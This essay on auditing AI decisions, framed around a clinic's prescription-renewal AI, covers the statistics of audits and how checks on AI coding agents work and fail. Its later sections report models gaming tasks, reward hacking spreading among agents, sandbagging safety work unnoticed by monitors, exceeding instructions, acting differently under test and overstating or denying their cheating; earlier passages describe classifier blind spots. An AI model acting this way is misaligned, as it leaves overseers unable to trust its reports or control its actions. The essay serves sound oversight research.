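In an early version that Anthropic has described, actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, went ahead unchecked. So did edits to files inside the project, because the user can inspect and reverse them later. Most other actions, including shell commands and requests to outside services, went to an AI classifier. A fast first stage flagged anything that looked risky, and a slower second stage reasoned about the flagged actions and decided which to block.

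The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and the second reduced this to 0.4 percent. But the second stage also released some actions that the first had rightly stopped, which raised misses from 6.6 percent to 17 percent on the 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. An automatic checker thus makes the same two kinds of error as a human reviewer, wrong overrides and misses.

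The classifier received the user's messages and Claude's actions, but not Claude's explanations, so that a persuasive justification couldn't influence it. It also didn't receive the results of earlier actions, because those might contain hostile instructions. As a result, it sometimes lacked the facts to judge an action. If Claude tried to cancel a job, for example, the classifier couldn't determine whether Claude had looked up the job's name or invented it.

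When auto mode blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions again. The user therefore reviews sessions with repeated blocks, but not a dangerous action that auto mode's classifier lets through.

OpenAI has built a similar system for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted environment and needed no approval. An AI reviewer checked the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found another way to continue in 4 of those cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. The reviewer correctly refused 90.3 percent of artificial test cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions. But Trębacz and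 colleagues caution that the reviewer isn't designed to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or act inside the restricted environment, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

The experiment with 1,053 testers suggests that an automatic check can catch far more than tired users do. Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is consistent with this, since serious unrequested harm was less than half as common in auto mode as under manual approval. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a ten-point scale, which would include deleting rows from a company's live database. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested. However, the comparison covers only sessions that its safety systems had flagged. If those systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode than in manual mode, auto mode would look safer even if it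 weren't. The comparison would be stronger if it gave the number of harmful sessions among all sessions in each mode.

Results also depend on the kind of mistake. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an outside stress test of an early version, found many misses when requests were deliberately vague about what the agent was allowed to change. Anthropic later strengthened the classifier after the AI safety company Apollo Research attacked it with artificial cases, and the share that got through fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

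### When the checker has the same blind spots

A checker's test score can overstate the share of errors it will catch in use, because it may miss the same errors that the AI makes. Suppose the clinic buys a checker that catches 90 percent of errors in a general test. The clinic's AI makes ten errors in a thousand renewals, so the checker should leave one. But if six of the ten happen because a summary omits a drug, and the checker reads the same summary, it can catch only 90 percent of the other four. That leaves 6.4 errors on average, a catch rate of 36 percent.

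Different language models often make the same mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors if they come from the same developer or are more accurate. A more accurate checker may therefore share more of its errors with the AI it checks.

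Adding more checkers doesn't necessarily solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, so the vote often confirmed the mistake. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains that comparing models can't expose an error if they are all wrong in the same consistent way, because their answers don't contradict each other.

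A different type of checker may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors that another type of model made when scoring the same work.

Other tests found much less overlap. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic check whether AI agents' work met a list of requirements. On average, the models' sets of errors overlapped by only 16.1 percent on research tasks and 20.6 percent on coding. Some models were too strict and others too lenient. The difference from the earlier results may come from the tasks, since models can pick the same tempting wrong answer to a multiple-choice question but can misjudge a long piece of work in many ways. A second model can therefore be useful, but measuring how useful requires testing it on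 the first model's errors.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) had each model judge wrong answers to medical questions about images. Some answers were the model's own and some came from other models, and it wasn't told which model had produced them. The clinic could test candidate checkers the same way on renewals that its physicians had corrected, and count how many of the AI's real errors each one caught.

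Giving the checker better information may help more than choosing a different model. Wu and colleagues tested the same AI approver with and without a report of each command's effects, on dangerous commands and harmless ones that looked identical. Without the report, 17.6 percent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the approver blocked 61.8 percent of the harmless tasks. With it, those figures fell to 7.8 percent and 1.0 percent. The clinic's equivalent would be a checker that reads the pharmacy's record of what the patient has collected. Even a simple program could then find the spironolactone, which both the AI and a physician reading its summary would miss.

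## How much evidence an audit needs

Before it stops reviewing renewals, the clinic needs to know that its AI errs less often than the break-even rate, which is 0.4 percent with the better physician. An audit covers a limited number of decisions, so some doubt remains even if it finds no errors. Auditors must check more decisions to demonstrate a lower error rate.

### What a clean record proves

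If an AI errs in a share p of its decisions and its errors are independent, its chance of getting n decisions in a row right is (1 − p)^n. An AI that errs 1 percent of the time has about a 37 percent chance of getting 100 in a row right, so 100 correct decisions are weak evidence that an AI has an error rate below 1 percent. The same AI has slightly less than a 5 percent chance of getting 299 in a row right, so auditors who find no errors in 299 decisions can rule out an error rate of 1 percent or more with 95 percent confidence.

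For any other limit p, solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the number of error-free decisions needed, n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p when p is small. After n decisions without an error, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 3/n. An error-free record for 250 patients, the size of one phase of Utah's renewal pilot, would rule out only error rates above about 1.2 percent.

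Confidence of 95 percent means that an AI exactly at the limit would pass the audit 5 percent of the time. The chance that an AI that passed is below the limit may not be 95 percent, because it also depends on how good the AI was likely to be before the audit.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this bound to eight sets of test questions for AI models, most of which check for harmful output. The largest had 2,100 questions. On a set of 520, a model that produced harmful output once in a thousand questions would still have a 59 percent chance of a clean result. Kaur sees some value in such tests, since 299 clean answers can rule out a harm rate of 1 percent, but wants developers to publish the upper bound instead of only reporting that they saw no harm.

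The rule also assumes that decisions are independent, but renewals for the same patient tend to be right or wrong together. Kaur recommends a standard correction, which divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ measures how closely results within a group agree. If 750 renewals came from 75 patients with ten each, and ρ were 0.1, they would provide only as much evidence as about 395 independent renewals.

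### When the audit finds errors

If the auditors find one error, they need about 4.7/p decisions to support the same claim, instead of 3/p. The sample must be large enough that an AI with an error rate of p would be unlikely to make only one error or none.

| Error rate to rule out | Decisions needed with no errors | With one error | With three errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 773 |
| 0.4% | about 750 | about 1,190 | about 1,940 |
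| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 7,800 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | about 7.8 million |

If an audit of 2,000 renewals finds four unsafe ones, the observed error rate is 0.2 percent, half the break-even rate. But the upper bound is about 0.46 percent, so the clinic still can't rule out that reviewing every renewal is worth the cost. With three errors, the upper bound would have been 0.39 percent, just below the break-even rate.

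Auditors who require a perfect record can also reject a good AI. One that errs in 0.1 percent of renewals, a quarter of the break-even rate, has a 47 percent chance of getting 750 in a row right. If the auditors instead plan to check 1,940 renewals and allow up to three errors, its chance of passing rises to about 87 percent, while an AI at the break-even rate still passes only 5 percent of the time.

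*CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing automated control systems, points out that the number of tests needed grows rapidly as the failure rate approaches the allowed limit. If an AI erred in 0.3 percent of renewals, an audit would have to check more than 20,000 renewals to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the error rate was below 0.4 percent.

### Why high stakes call for large audits

Combining 3/p with the formula for the break-even error rate gives the number of clean decisions that would justify dropping review:

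n ≈ 3 × (c × L + f × M) / (r + d + f × M)

As before, c is the catch rate, L is the loss from an uncaught error, f is the share of correct decisions the reviewer reverses, M is the cost of each reversal, and r + d is the cost of review and delay. With the better physician and a loss of $5,000 per error, this comes to about 750. With the weaker physician, who catches 13.6 percent of errors, it is about 170, because the clinic would lose less by dropping that physician's review.

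If an uncaught error cost $500,000 instead of $5,000, the break-even rate with the better physician would fall to about 0.004 percent, and the audit would need about 75,000 clean decisions instead of 750. At 10,000 renewals a month, the clinic would need seven and a half months to handle that many, instead of two or three days. If a careful check costs $30, the larger audit would cost $2.25 million. Dropping review saves at most about $12 per renewal, so the audit would take more than a year and a half to pay for itself, even if the AI then made no mistakes.

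Decisions with high stakes and rare failures are therefore the hardest to audit. When an error can cause a severe loss, even a very low error rate matters, and demonstrating such a low rate takes a great many decisions. Frequent errors would show up in a small audit, and minor ones wouldn't require such a low rate. High-stakes decisions are also often uncommon. A hospital that made 500 of them a year would need 150 years to collect 75,000.

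### How far a driverless car would have to drive

In *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the zero-failure formula, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time of the report, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles.

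That is the most favourable case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars' true death rate were 20 percent below the human one, they would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating an improvement, which would take the same fleet roughly 500 years. Most of the increase comes from having to distinguish two similar rates.

Testing for less serious events takes less driving because they are more common. The cars would need to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a crash, to show that they match the reported human rates. Crash rates can stand in for death rates only if the two fall together. They might not, because a car could avoid most minor collisions and still have a rare fault that makes it fail at high speed.

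Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't establish safety before launch by test driving alone. They recommended adding simulations and other tests, running pilot programmes, and designing regulations that change as evidence accumulates.

### Reliability that testing cannot establish

Software engineers had faced the same problem much earlier. Butler and Finelli considered a flight control system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Such a system would fail about once in ten billion hours. Testers would wait more than a million years on average for one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

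The two NASA researchers allowed one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly. If a system handled one input a month and a test took a tenth of a second, the million years would shrink to 16 days. The renewal AI is a little like this, since it could process 75,000 old requests far faster than patients send new ones. But Butler and Finelli added that testers must also determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. In the clinic, physicians would have to check the answers.

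*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes this limit in terms of odds. After a system has run for some period without failing, an observer who began with no opinion about it should give even odds that it will run for the same period again. The observer would therefore have to see a billion hours without failure before giving even odds on another billion. For the clinic, 750 renewals without an error would leave about an even chance of at least one error in the next 750.

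A limit of one failure in a billion hours can be reasonable, because a system that fails at that rate still has about a 10 percent chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini asked whether a good development process could provide the confidence that testing alone cannot. If a method had succeeded in all ten of its past uses, an observer with no earlier opinion would give the next use an 11/12 (92 percent) chance of success, which is far too low. Adding a long test without failures would help only modestly. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

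### Adding evidence from before the test

The 3/n bound leaves out what the auditors already knew about the system. Bayesian methods include this knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and update it with the test results. When a test finds few or no failures, the resulting estimate depends heavily on the prior, and a prior chosen for mathematical convenience can add unjustified confidence.

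Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, reduce this danger by asking the assessor for only a few defensible beliefs, mainly their confidence that the system meets its design goal. The method then uses the prior that gives the least favourable answer among all those that fit these beliefs.

In the clinic, for example, earlier tests might justify 90 percent confidence that the AI errs in no more than 0.004 percent of renewals, a hundredth of the break-even rate. The audit has to raise that confidence to 95 percent, which means roughly doubling the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. In the least favourable case, an AI that isn't that accurate has an error rate barely above 0.4 percent, which makes it hardest to tell from a good one. It would get 190 renewals in a row right about 47 percent of the time, while the good AI would do so about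 99 percent of the time. A run of 190 correct decisions therefore roughly doubles the odds, so the clinic needs 190 instead of 750. If it began with only 10 percent confidence, it would need about 1,300.

For driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues found that 90 percent prior confidence that the death rate is a hundred times lower than that of human drivers would cut the required driving from 275 million miles to 69 million. With 10 percent confidence, it would rise to 476 million. By then, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles autonomously.

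The prior reduces the amount of road testing needed, but 90 percent confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers is a lot to assume before testing starts. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on simulations, the record of similar systems, and simple backup systems that can stop the car without relying on machine learning. Engineers can verify such a backup far more thoroughly than a neural network. The clinic's equivalent might be a short program that blocks known dangerous drug combinations. A developer's general assurance that its model is excellent would not be enough. Strigini (2025) warns in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses are "so often wrong" when they conclude that accidents are sufficiently improbable.

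A test without failures also can't support a claim stronger than the goal in the prior, and a failure means much more testing. If one death occurred during the test, the cars would need to drive 3.9 billion miles to show a rate below about 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles under this method, even with the 90 percent prior. They would need 1.15 billion miles under a conventional prior that treats all rates as equally likely.

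Changing the software also weakens the evidence already collected. After 69 million clean miles with one version, an assessor who was 99 percent confident that the next version was no worse would need another 19 million miles, while one who was 80 percent confident would need 170 million.

### Showing that an AI is no worse than a person

An organisation may only want to know whether its AI is as good as the people who do the job now. Researchers test for this by trying to show non-inferiority, which means that the AI is not worse by more than a margin they fixed in advance. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, as *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) notes, because a small study can miss a large difference.

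Drug trials often work this way. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes one that compared lower and higher doses of amoxicillin, and shorter and longer courses, in children with pneumonia. The researchers would accept the reduced treatment if they could rule out a result more than 8 percentage points worse. The difference was 0.1 points, with an interval from 3.8 points better to 3.9 points worse, so the reduced treatment passed.

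If physicians and the AI each err in 2 percent of renewals and the margin is half a percentage point, the number of cases needed in each arm of the study is

(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 0.005² ≈ 9,700

The 1.645 sets a 5 percent limit on the chance of passing an AI that is worse by the full margin, and the 0.842 gives an equally good AI an 80 percent chance of passing. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) recommends a stricter standard for drugs, equivalent to a 2.5 percent chance of wrongly passing. Applying that standard here would raise the number to about 12,300.

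The margin has a much larger effect, because halving it quadruples the number of cases. With a 90 percent success rate and a 5-point margin, the sample size program *artbin* gives only 457 cases per arm. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found that trials comparing percentages typically used a margin of 8 points, and the smallest margin was half a point. If physicians err in 2 percent of renewals, a margin of 8 points would let an AI err in 10 percent, and even half a point would allow a quarter more errors than physicians make.

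*Superiority and non-inferiority* recommends setting the margin at the smallest difference that matters to clinicians and patients. The clinic could also calculate a margin from its costs. Dropping review saves about $12 per renewal and each extra error costs $5,000, so dropping it saves money only if it adds fewer than 0.24 errors per hundred renewals. With that margin and the same 2 percent error rates, the study would need about 42,000 cases per arm.

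The study can be smaller if the AI is better than physicians: with an AI error rate of 1.5 percent, about 2,100 cases per arm are enough for the half-point margin. The AI and the physicians could also decide the same 9,700 past requests, instead of a separate 9,700 each, and would need fewer if they tended to err on the same requests.

### Which person to compare it with

The result also depends on which people the AI has to match. Kalra and Paddock used the average for all American driving, including by drunk, distracted or tired drivers. Alcohol was a factor in 41 percent of fatal crashes. A car that matched this average could be more dangerous than a sober, attentive taxi driver. The average also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

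*Humans vs. Machines* sets a higher standard by testing whether AI agents that analyse software are at most one point worse at understanding it than the top human performers. That comparison makes sense if an organisation can assign its best people to the work. But most patients don't get the best physician in the country, and rejecting an AI because that physician would do better may leave them with one who does worse than the AI.

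Sometimes no human is available. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of a surgical robot that could reduce risk, even if it were only moderately dependable, by operating where human surgeons could not. Likewise, an AI that made as many mistakes as an average physician could help patients who would otherwise run out of pills while waiting for an appointment.

The fairest baseline is the best alternative the organisation could realistically provide. For a clinic whose physicians already check the AI, that is the AI with review. An AI that errs in 2 percent of renewals may be as good as a physician working alone, but if the better physician checked it, only 0.8 percent of renewals would contain an uncaught error. Being as good as a physician is therefore not enough to justify removing the reviewer.

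### When experts disagree about the right answer

All these calculations assume that the auditors know which decisions were wrong. Auditors score the AI against a reference standard, a set of answers they treat as correct, but those answers usually come from people who make mistakes and disagree. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that the criticisms made by two human reviewers of the same scientific paper overlapped by only 3.4 percent. A renewal leaves far less room for disagreement than an open-ended critique, but physicians can still differ about a borderline kidney test.

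Errors in the reference standard matter most when the AI makes very few of its own. If physicians' answers are wrong in 1 percent of cases, a perfect AI will appear to make seven or eight errors in 750 renewals and fail the audit. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) found that one reviewer's judgement is much noisier than the average of several. Averaging a panel's views therefore helps, but using a panel for every case multiplies the cost.

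As when checking overrides, the clinic could save money by showing the panel only the cases where a single physician and the AI disagree. The panel would correct many false alarms this way, but if the physician and the AI both missed the spironolactone, the clinic would count the case as a success. The panel should therefore also review the full records for a random sample of the cases where they agree.

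An audit can also test whether the AI disagrees with experts more than they disagree with one another. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025) examines such tests for software that detects seizures in newborns. In one of them, the AI passes if the confidence interval for its agreement with the experts' consensus overlaps the interval for the experts' agreement with each other. This test suits tasks with no certain answer, but it is easier to pass with fewer cases, because the intervals are wider and more likely to overlap.

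Following what happens to patients avoids some of these disputes. Auditors can see if a patient's potassium rises dangerously after the AI renews a drug, but if the AI refuses, they can't see what the drug would have done. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the same difficulty with a car's safety monitor, since a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Assessors have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, and the answer depends on their model.

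### Severity, subgroups and repeated looks

An audit also has to record the type of each error, because some errors are far more serious than others. Salako and Muhammad found that when a record shows only that a system failed, and not whether the failure was a false alarm or a missed danger, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even if they try to use the data cautiously.

The clinic could add up the costs of errors instead of counting every error equally, but a modest audit will probably contain none of the rarest and worst ones. The clinic therefore needs a separate limit for severe errors. An audit of 750 clean renewals can support the 0.4 percent limit for ordinary errors. If some errors would cost $500,000, the limit for those is 0.004 percent, and supporting it would take 75,000 clean renewals.

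Good overall results can also hide poor results for one group of patients. If 5 percent of patients have kidney disease, an audit of 3,000 renewals will include about 150 for those patients. Finding no errors among those 150 rules out only an error rate above 2 percent. To rule out a rate above 0.4 percent for these patients, the auditors would have to check about 15,000 randomly chosen renewals, or select 750 from patients with kidney disease. If they oversample, they can still estimate the overall error rate by weighting each group by how common it is in practice, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) suggests.

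Setting a minimum result for every group makes a good AI more likely to fail the audit by chance. If it has a 90 percent chance of passing in each of ten groups, it has about a 35 percent chance of passing in all of them. The clinic could set separate minimums only for groups in which it has a medical reason to expect problems, and have physicians keep reviewing cases from groups that are too small to test.

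Finally, auditors can get a false pass by looking at the results too often. An AI at the 0.4 percent limit has a 5 percent chance of making no errors in 750 decisions. If the clinic keeps auditing fresh batches of 750 until one has no errors, the chance that this AI passes within ten attempts is about 40 percent. Extending a single audit increases the risk less. If auditors who find one error in the first 750 decisions continue to 1,190 and pass the AI if they find no more, the chance of wrongly passing it rises from 5 percent to nearly 8 percent.

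Auditors can safely check the results early if they plan the checks in advance. They could accept the AI after about 920 renewals with no errors, or after about 1,390 with no more than one. Each check then has at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing an AI whose error rate is at the limit, so the total chance of passing it stays within 5 percent. *CORE-RL* recommends extending a test only while the early results leave a realistic chance of success. Stopping a hopeless audit early saves money and can't let a bad AI through, provided the clinic doesn't discard the failed attempt and start again.

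## Why a system that passed an audit can fail in use

An audit that finds no errors in 750 renewals puts the AI's error rate below 0.4 percent, but that limit applies to later renewals only if they resemble the audited ones and the same AI decides them in the same way. Either condition can fail without anyone at the clinic noticing. A larger audit would only measure the earlier error rate more precisely.

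### Different patients

Epic Systems, which makes software for medical records, sells a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported that when the model scored one patient with sepsis and one without, it gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 76 to 83 percent of the time. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found a rate of 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18 percent of all patients.

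The hospital's patients may explain only part of the gap, because the researchers also defined sepsis differently from Epic. A clearer case of distribution shift came from the same hospital in April 2020. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hospital had to switch the model off because the pandemic had changed its patients and the model was raising spurious alerts.

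Even a modest change in the mix of patients can make an audit's result out of date. Suppose the renewal AI errs in 3 percent of requests from nursing home patients and 0.2 percent of all others. If nursing home patients make up 2 percent of requests during the audit, the overall error rate is about 0.26 percent, below the break-even rate of 0.4 percent. If the clinic then signs a contract with a nursing home and these patients' share rises to 20 percent, the overall rate becomes 0.76 percent, even though the error rate for each group has not changed.

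The clinic can watch for this by counting its patients, without checking any decisions. In this example, review is worth its cost again once nursing home patients make more than about 7 percent of requests. But counting works only for differences that the clinic thought to record. It would not reveal, for example, that the AI didn't know the interactions of a drug new to the market.

Removing the reviewer can also change the cases the AI handles. While physicians approve every renewal, they may correct out-of-date medicine lists as they go. Once they stop reviewing renewals, the lists the AI depends on slowly get worse. The audit would have tested the AI on records that physicians were still correcting.

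### A different model

An audit result applies only to the version of the AI system that was audited. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security startup, measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from the same generation, in 18.6 percent. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google had released in September, cheated in 62.8 percent, according to *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes*. The gap shows that a good result for one model is weak evidence about another from the same company. It doesn't show what a routine update would do, because these models differ in more than their version number.

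Newer versions of a model are often better, but not at everything. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found in testing that the model went beyond its instructions more often than two earlier OpenAI models. An unchanged error rate can also become unacceptable if each error does more harm. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's warning that more capable models could do more harm by cheating even if they cheated no more often. In the clinic's formula, a larger loss per error lowers the break-even rate, so an AI that had passed could later fail even if its error rate stayed the same.

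Models also change quickly. Gemini 3.8 Flash was Google's third Flash model in six weeks (Oberoi, 2026, *Gemini 3.8 Flash is out with a new focus on cybersecurity*). If the clinic needed 75,000 clean renewals, the audit would take seven and a half months, and at that pace Google would release about ten new versions before it ended.

The clinic could ask its supplier to keep the audited version running, but suppliers retire old models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI models on easy questions, had to leave out Gemini 3.5 Flash because Google had retired it and was redirecting requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Software that requested the old model by name would have received answers from the new one. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Assurance* that a supplier's update can silently change how every part of an application behaves.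 They consider a single passing run weak evidence and recommend running tests continuously.

Comparing two versions takes much less physician time than auditing one, because no physician has to read the requests on which they agree. The clinic could run both versions on 10,000 recent requests. If their answers differed on 50, physicians would examine those 50 and might find that the new version had corrected 10 errors and introduced 30. Its error rate would then be about 0.2 percentage points higher than the old version's, for example 0.5 percent instead of 0.3. The comparison can't find errors that both versions make, so it can update an earlier audit but not replace one.

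### Consistency and average accuracy

Even the same version of a system can answer the same question differently on different days, so Kelly and colleagues tested consistency. Their 544 questions form 136 groups of four, each with one original question and three close variants, such as the same puzzle with different names. They ran 18 models six times on each question and estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times out of four, which requires sixteen correct answers in a row.

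| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |

The five best models scored 96 to 98 percent on single tries but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right every time. Some failures were refusals, which in a clinic would send the request to a person. Refusals lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score from 67.4 to 63.0 percent, but 95 percent of failed attempts across all models were wrong answers. The questions are unusually hard for AI, because the researchers kept only those that at least one model had got wrong during development. A clinic therefore can't use the results to estimate how often an AI will fail on ordinary work.

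An average can hide different patterns of error. If the best models had made their mistakes at random, they would have got all sixteen right only about 60 percent of the time. They did better because some of their mistakes recurred on the same questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

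The pattern of errors matters to patients. Suppose an AI decides prescription renewals correctly 97 percent of the time, and each patient renews every three months for four years, or sixteen times. If the errors occur at random, about 39 percent of patients will receive at least one wrong decision. If the AI always fails with the same kind of patient, 3 percent will receive sixteen wrong decisions and the rest will receive none. An audit that checks one renewal per patient would find the same error rate in both cases. Auditors would have to run the same requests several times to tell the two cases apart.

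They should also vary the requests slightly. When one of the twelve best models failed any of the four questions in a group, it failed only one of them 61 to 85 percent of the time, so a correct answer to one version didn't guarantee a correct answer to a near copy. In 8 percent of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar form of a puzzle and overlooked a detail the researchers had changed. The clinic could run a similar test by taking a safe renewal and adding spironolactone to the patient's medicines, or by listing the same medicines in a different order.

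### The same mistake everywhere

Different people make different mistakes, while every copy of an AI can make the same one. Suppose 100 physicians each have five patients who take a certain drug. A regulator warns that the drug has become dangerous for these patients and that nobody should renew it for them. Each physician has a 4 percent chance of missing the warning and renewing the drug for all five. On average, four physicians miss it, which causes 20 unsafe renewals. If they miss it independently, there will be more than 50 unsafe renewals only about once in 450 such warnings.

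Now suppose one AI handles all 10,000 patients and also has a 4 percent chance of missing the warning. The average is still 20 unsafe renewals, but in 24 cases out of 25 there are none, and in the twenty-fifth there are 500 at once. A local hospital might cope with 20 patients whose potassium was dangerously high, but not with 500, so the harm could grow faster than the number of errors.

An ordinary audit is poorly suited to finding this risk. If the warning comes after the audit, no audited renewal can show how the AI will respond to it. Even an audit that included 500 patients affected by one warning would test the AI's response to that same warning 500 times. The auditors would learn more from 50 invented warnings with ten patients each. It is easier to notice 500 identical errors than 20 scattered ones, and correcting the AI fixes them all, but this helps only if someone is checking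 for errors and the harm takes time to develop.

Different models can make the same mistake. In one group of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models Kelly and colleagues tested failed on the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 of the group's 89 failed attempts.

AI agents can also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could cheat on a task to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Many agents copied cheats that they knew a reviewer had rejected, so catching a cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading. The tasks invited cheating, so these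 rates may not apply to ordinary work. But an audit that tested each agent alone would have missed most of this behaviour. If the clinic's renewal AI shares notes with a scheduling agent and a billing agent, the auditors need to test all three together.

### Behaving differently under test

An audit can also mislead because the AI does better in tests than in use, often without any strategy on its part. If the auditors use old requests and leave the whole record open, the AI may see the physician's decision or a potassium result from the following month. NIST, the US standards agency, calls a similar problem solution contamination, in which an agent solves a test with information it wouldn't have in the real setting. Developers may also adjust a system until it does well on a known set of questions, and its score then no longer shows how well it does on other cases. Gray Swan keeps its test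 questions private for this reason, and Kelly and colleagues published only about a fifth of theirs.

Recent work suggests that some advanced models also take account of being tested or trained. Apollo Research reported in October 2026 that one model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its behaviour in training will shape later models. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra quietly underperformed on some safety research tasks and that the company's monitors mostly missed it (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*). In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that leading models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Auditors therefore can't assume that an advanced model behaves the same way when it recognises a test, though none of this shows that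 a prescription program would behave better for its auditors.

More test cases of the same kind don't solve this problem. Suppose an AI errs in 0.1 percent of renewals it identifies as tests and in 1 percent of real ones. With 75,000 test cases, the auditors would measure the first rate to within about 0.02 percentage points and learn nothing about the second, which is two and a half times the break-even rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures in its own tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

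Counts of detected cheating may also be too low. UK AISI treats its own figures as lower bounds because the automated monitor may miss some cheating, however many runs it checks.

It is better to choose the audited cases after the AI has decided them. If the clinic picks 200 at random from a month of real requests that the AI has already handled, the AI can't have given those 200 special treatment, because they hadn't been selected when it decided them. The clinic can do this safely while physicians still approve every renewal, by saving the AI's original answers. But an AI could also behave differently once the physicians stop checking, so the random checks would have to continue after that.

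### The AI's own account

An AI's reports about its own work can also be wrong, even though reading them might save auditors time. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. One achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and the other 2 percent, and their write-ups overstated these results. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when UK AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

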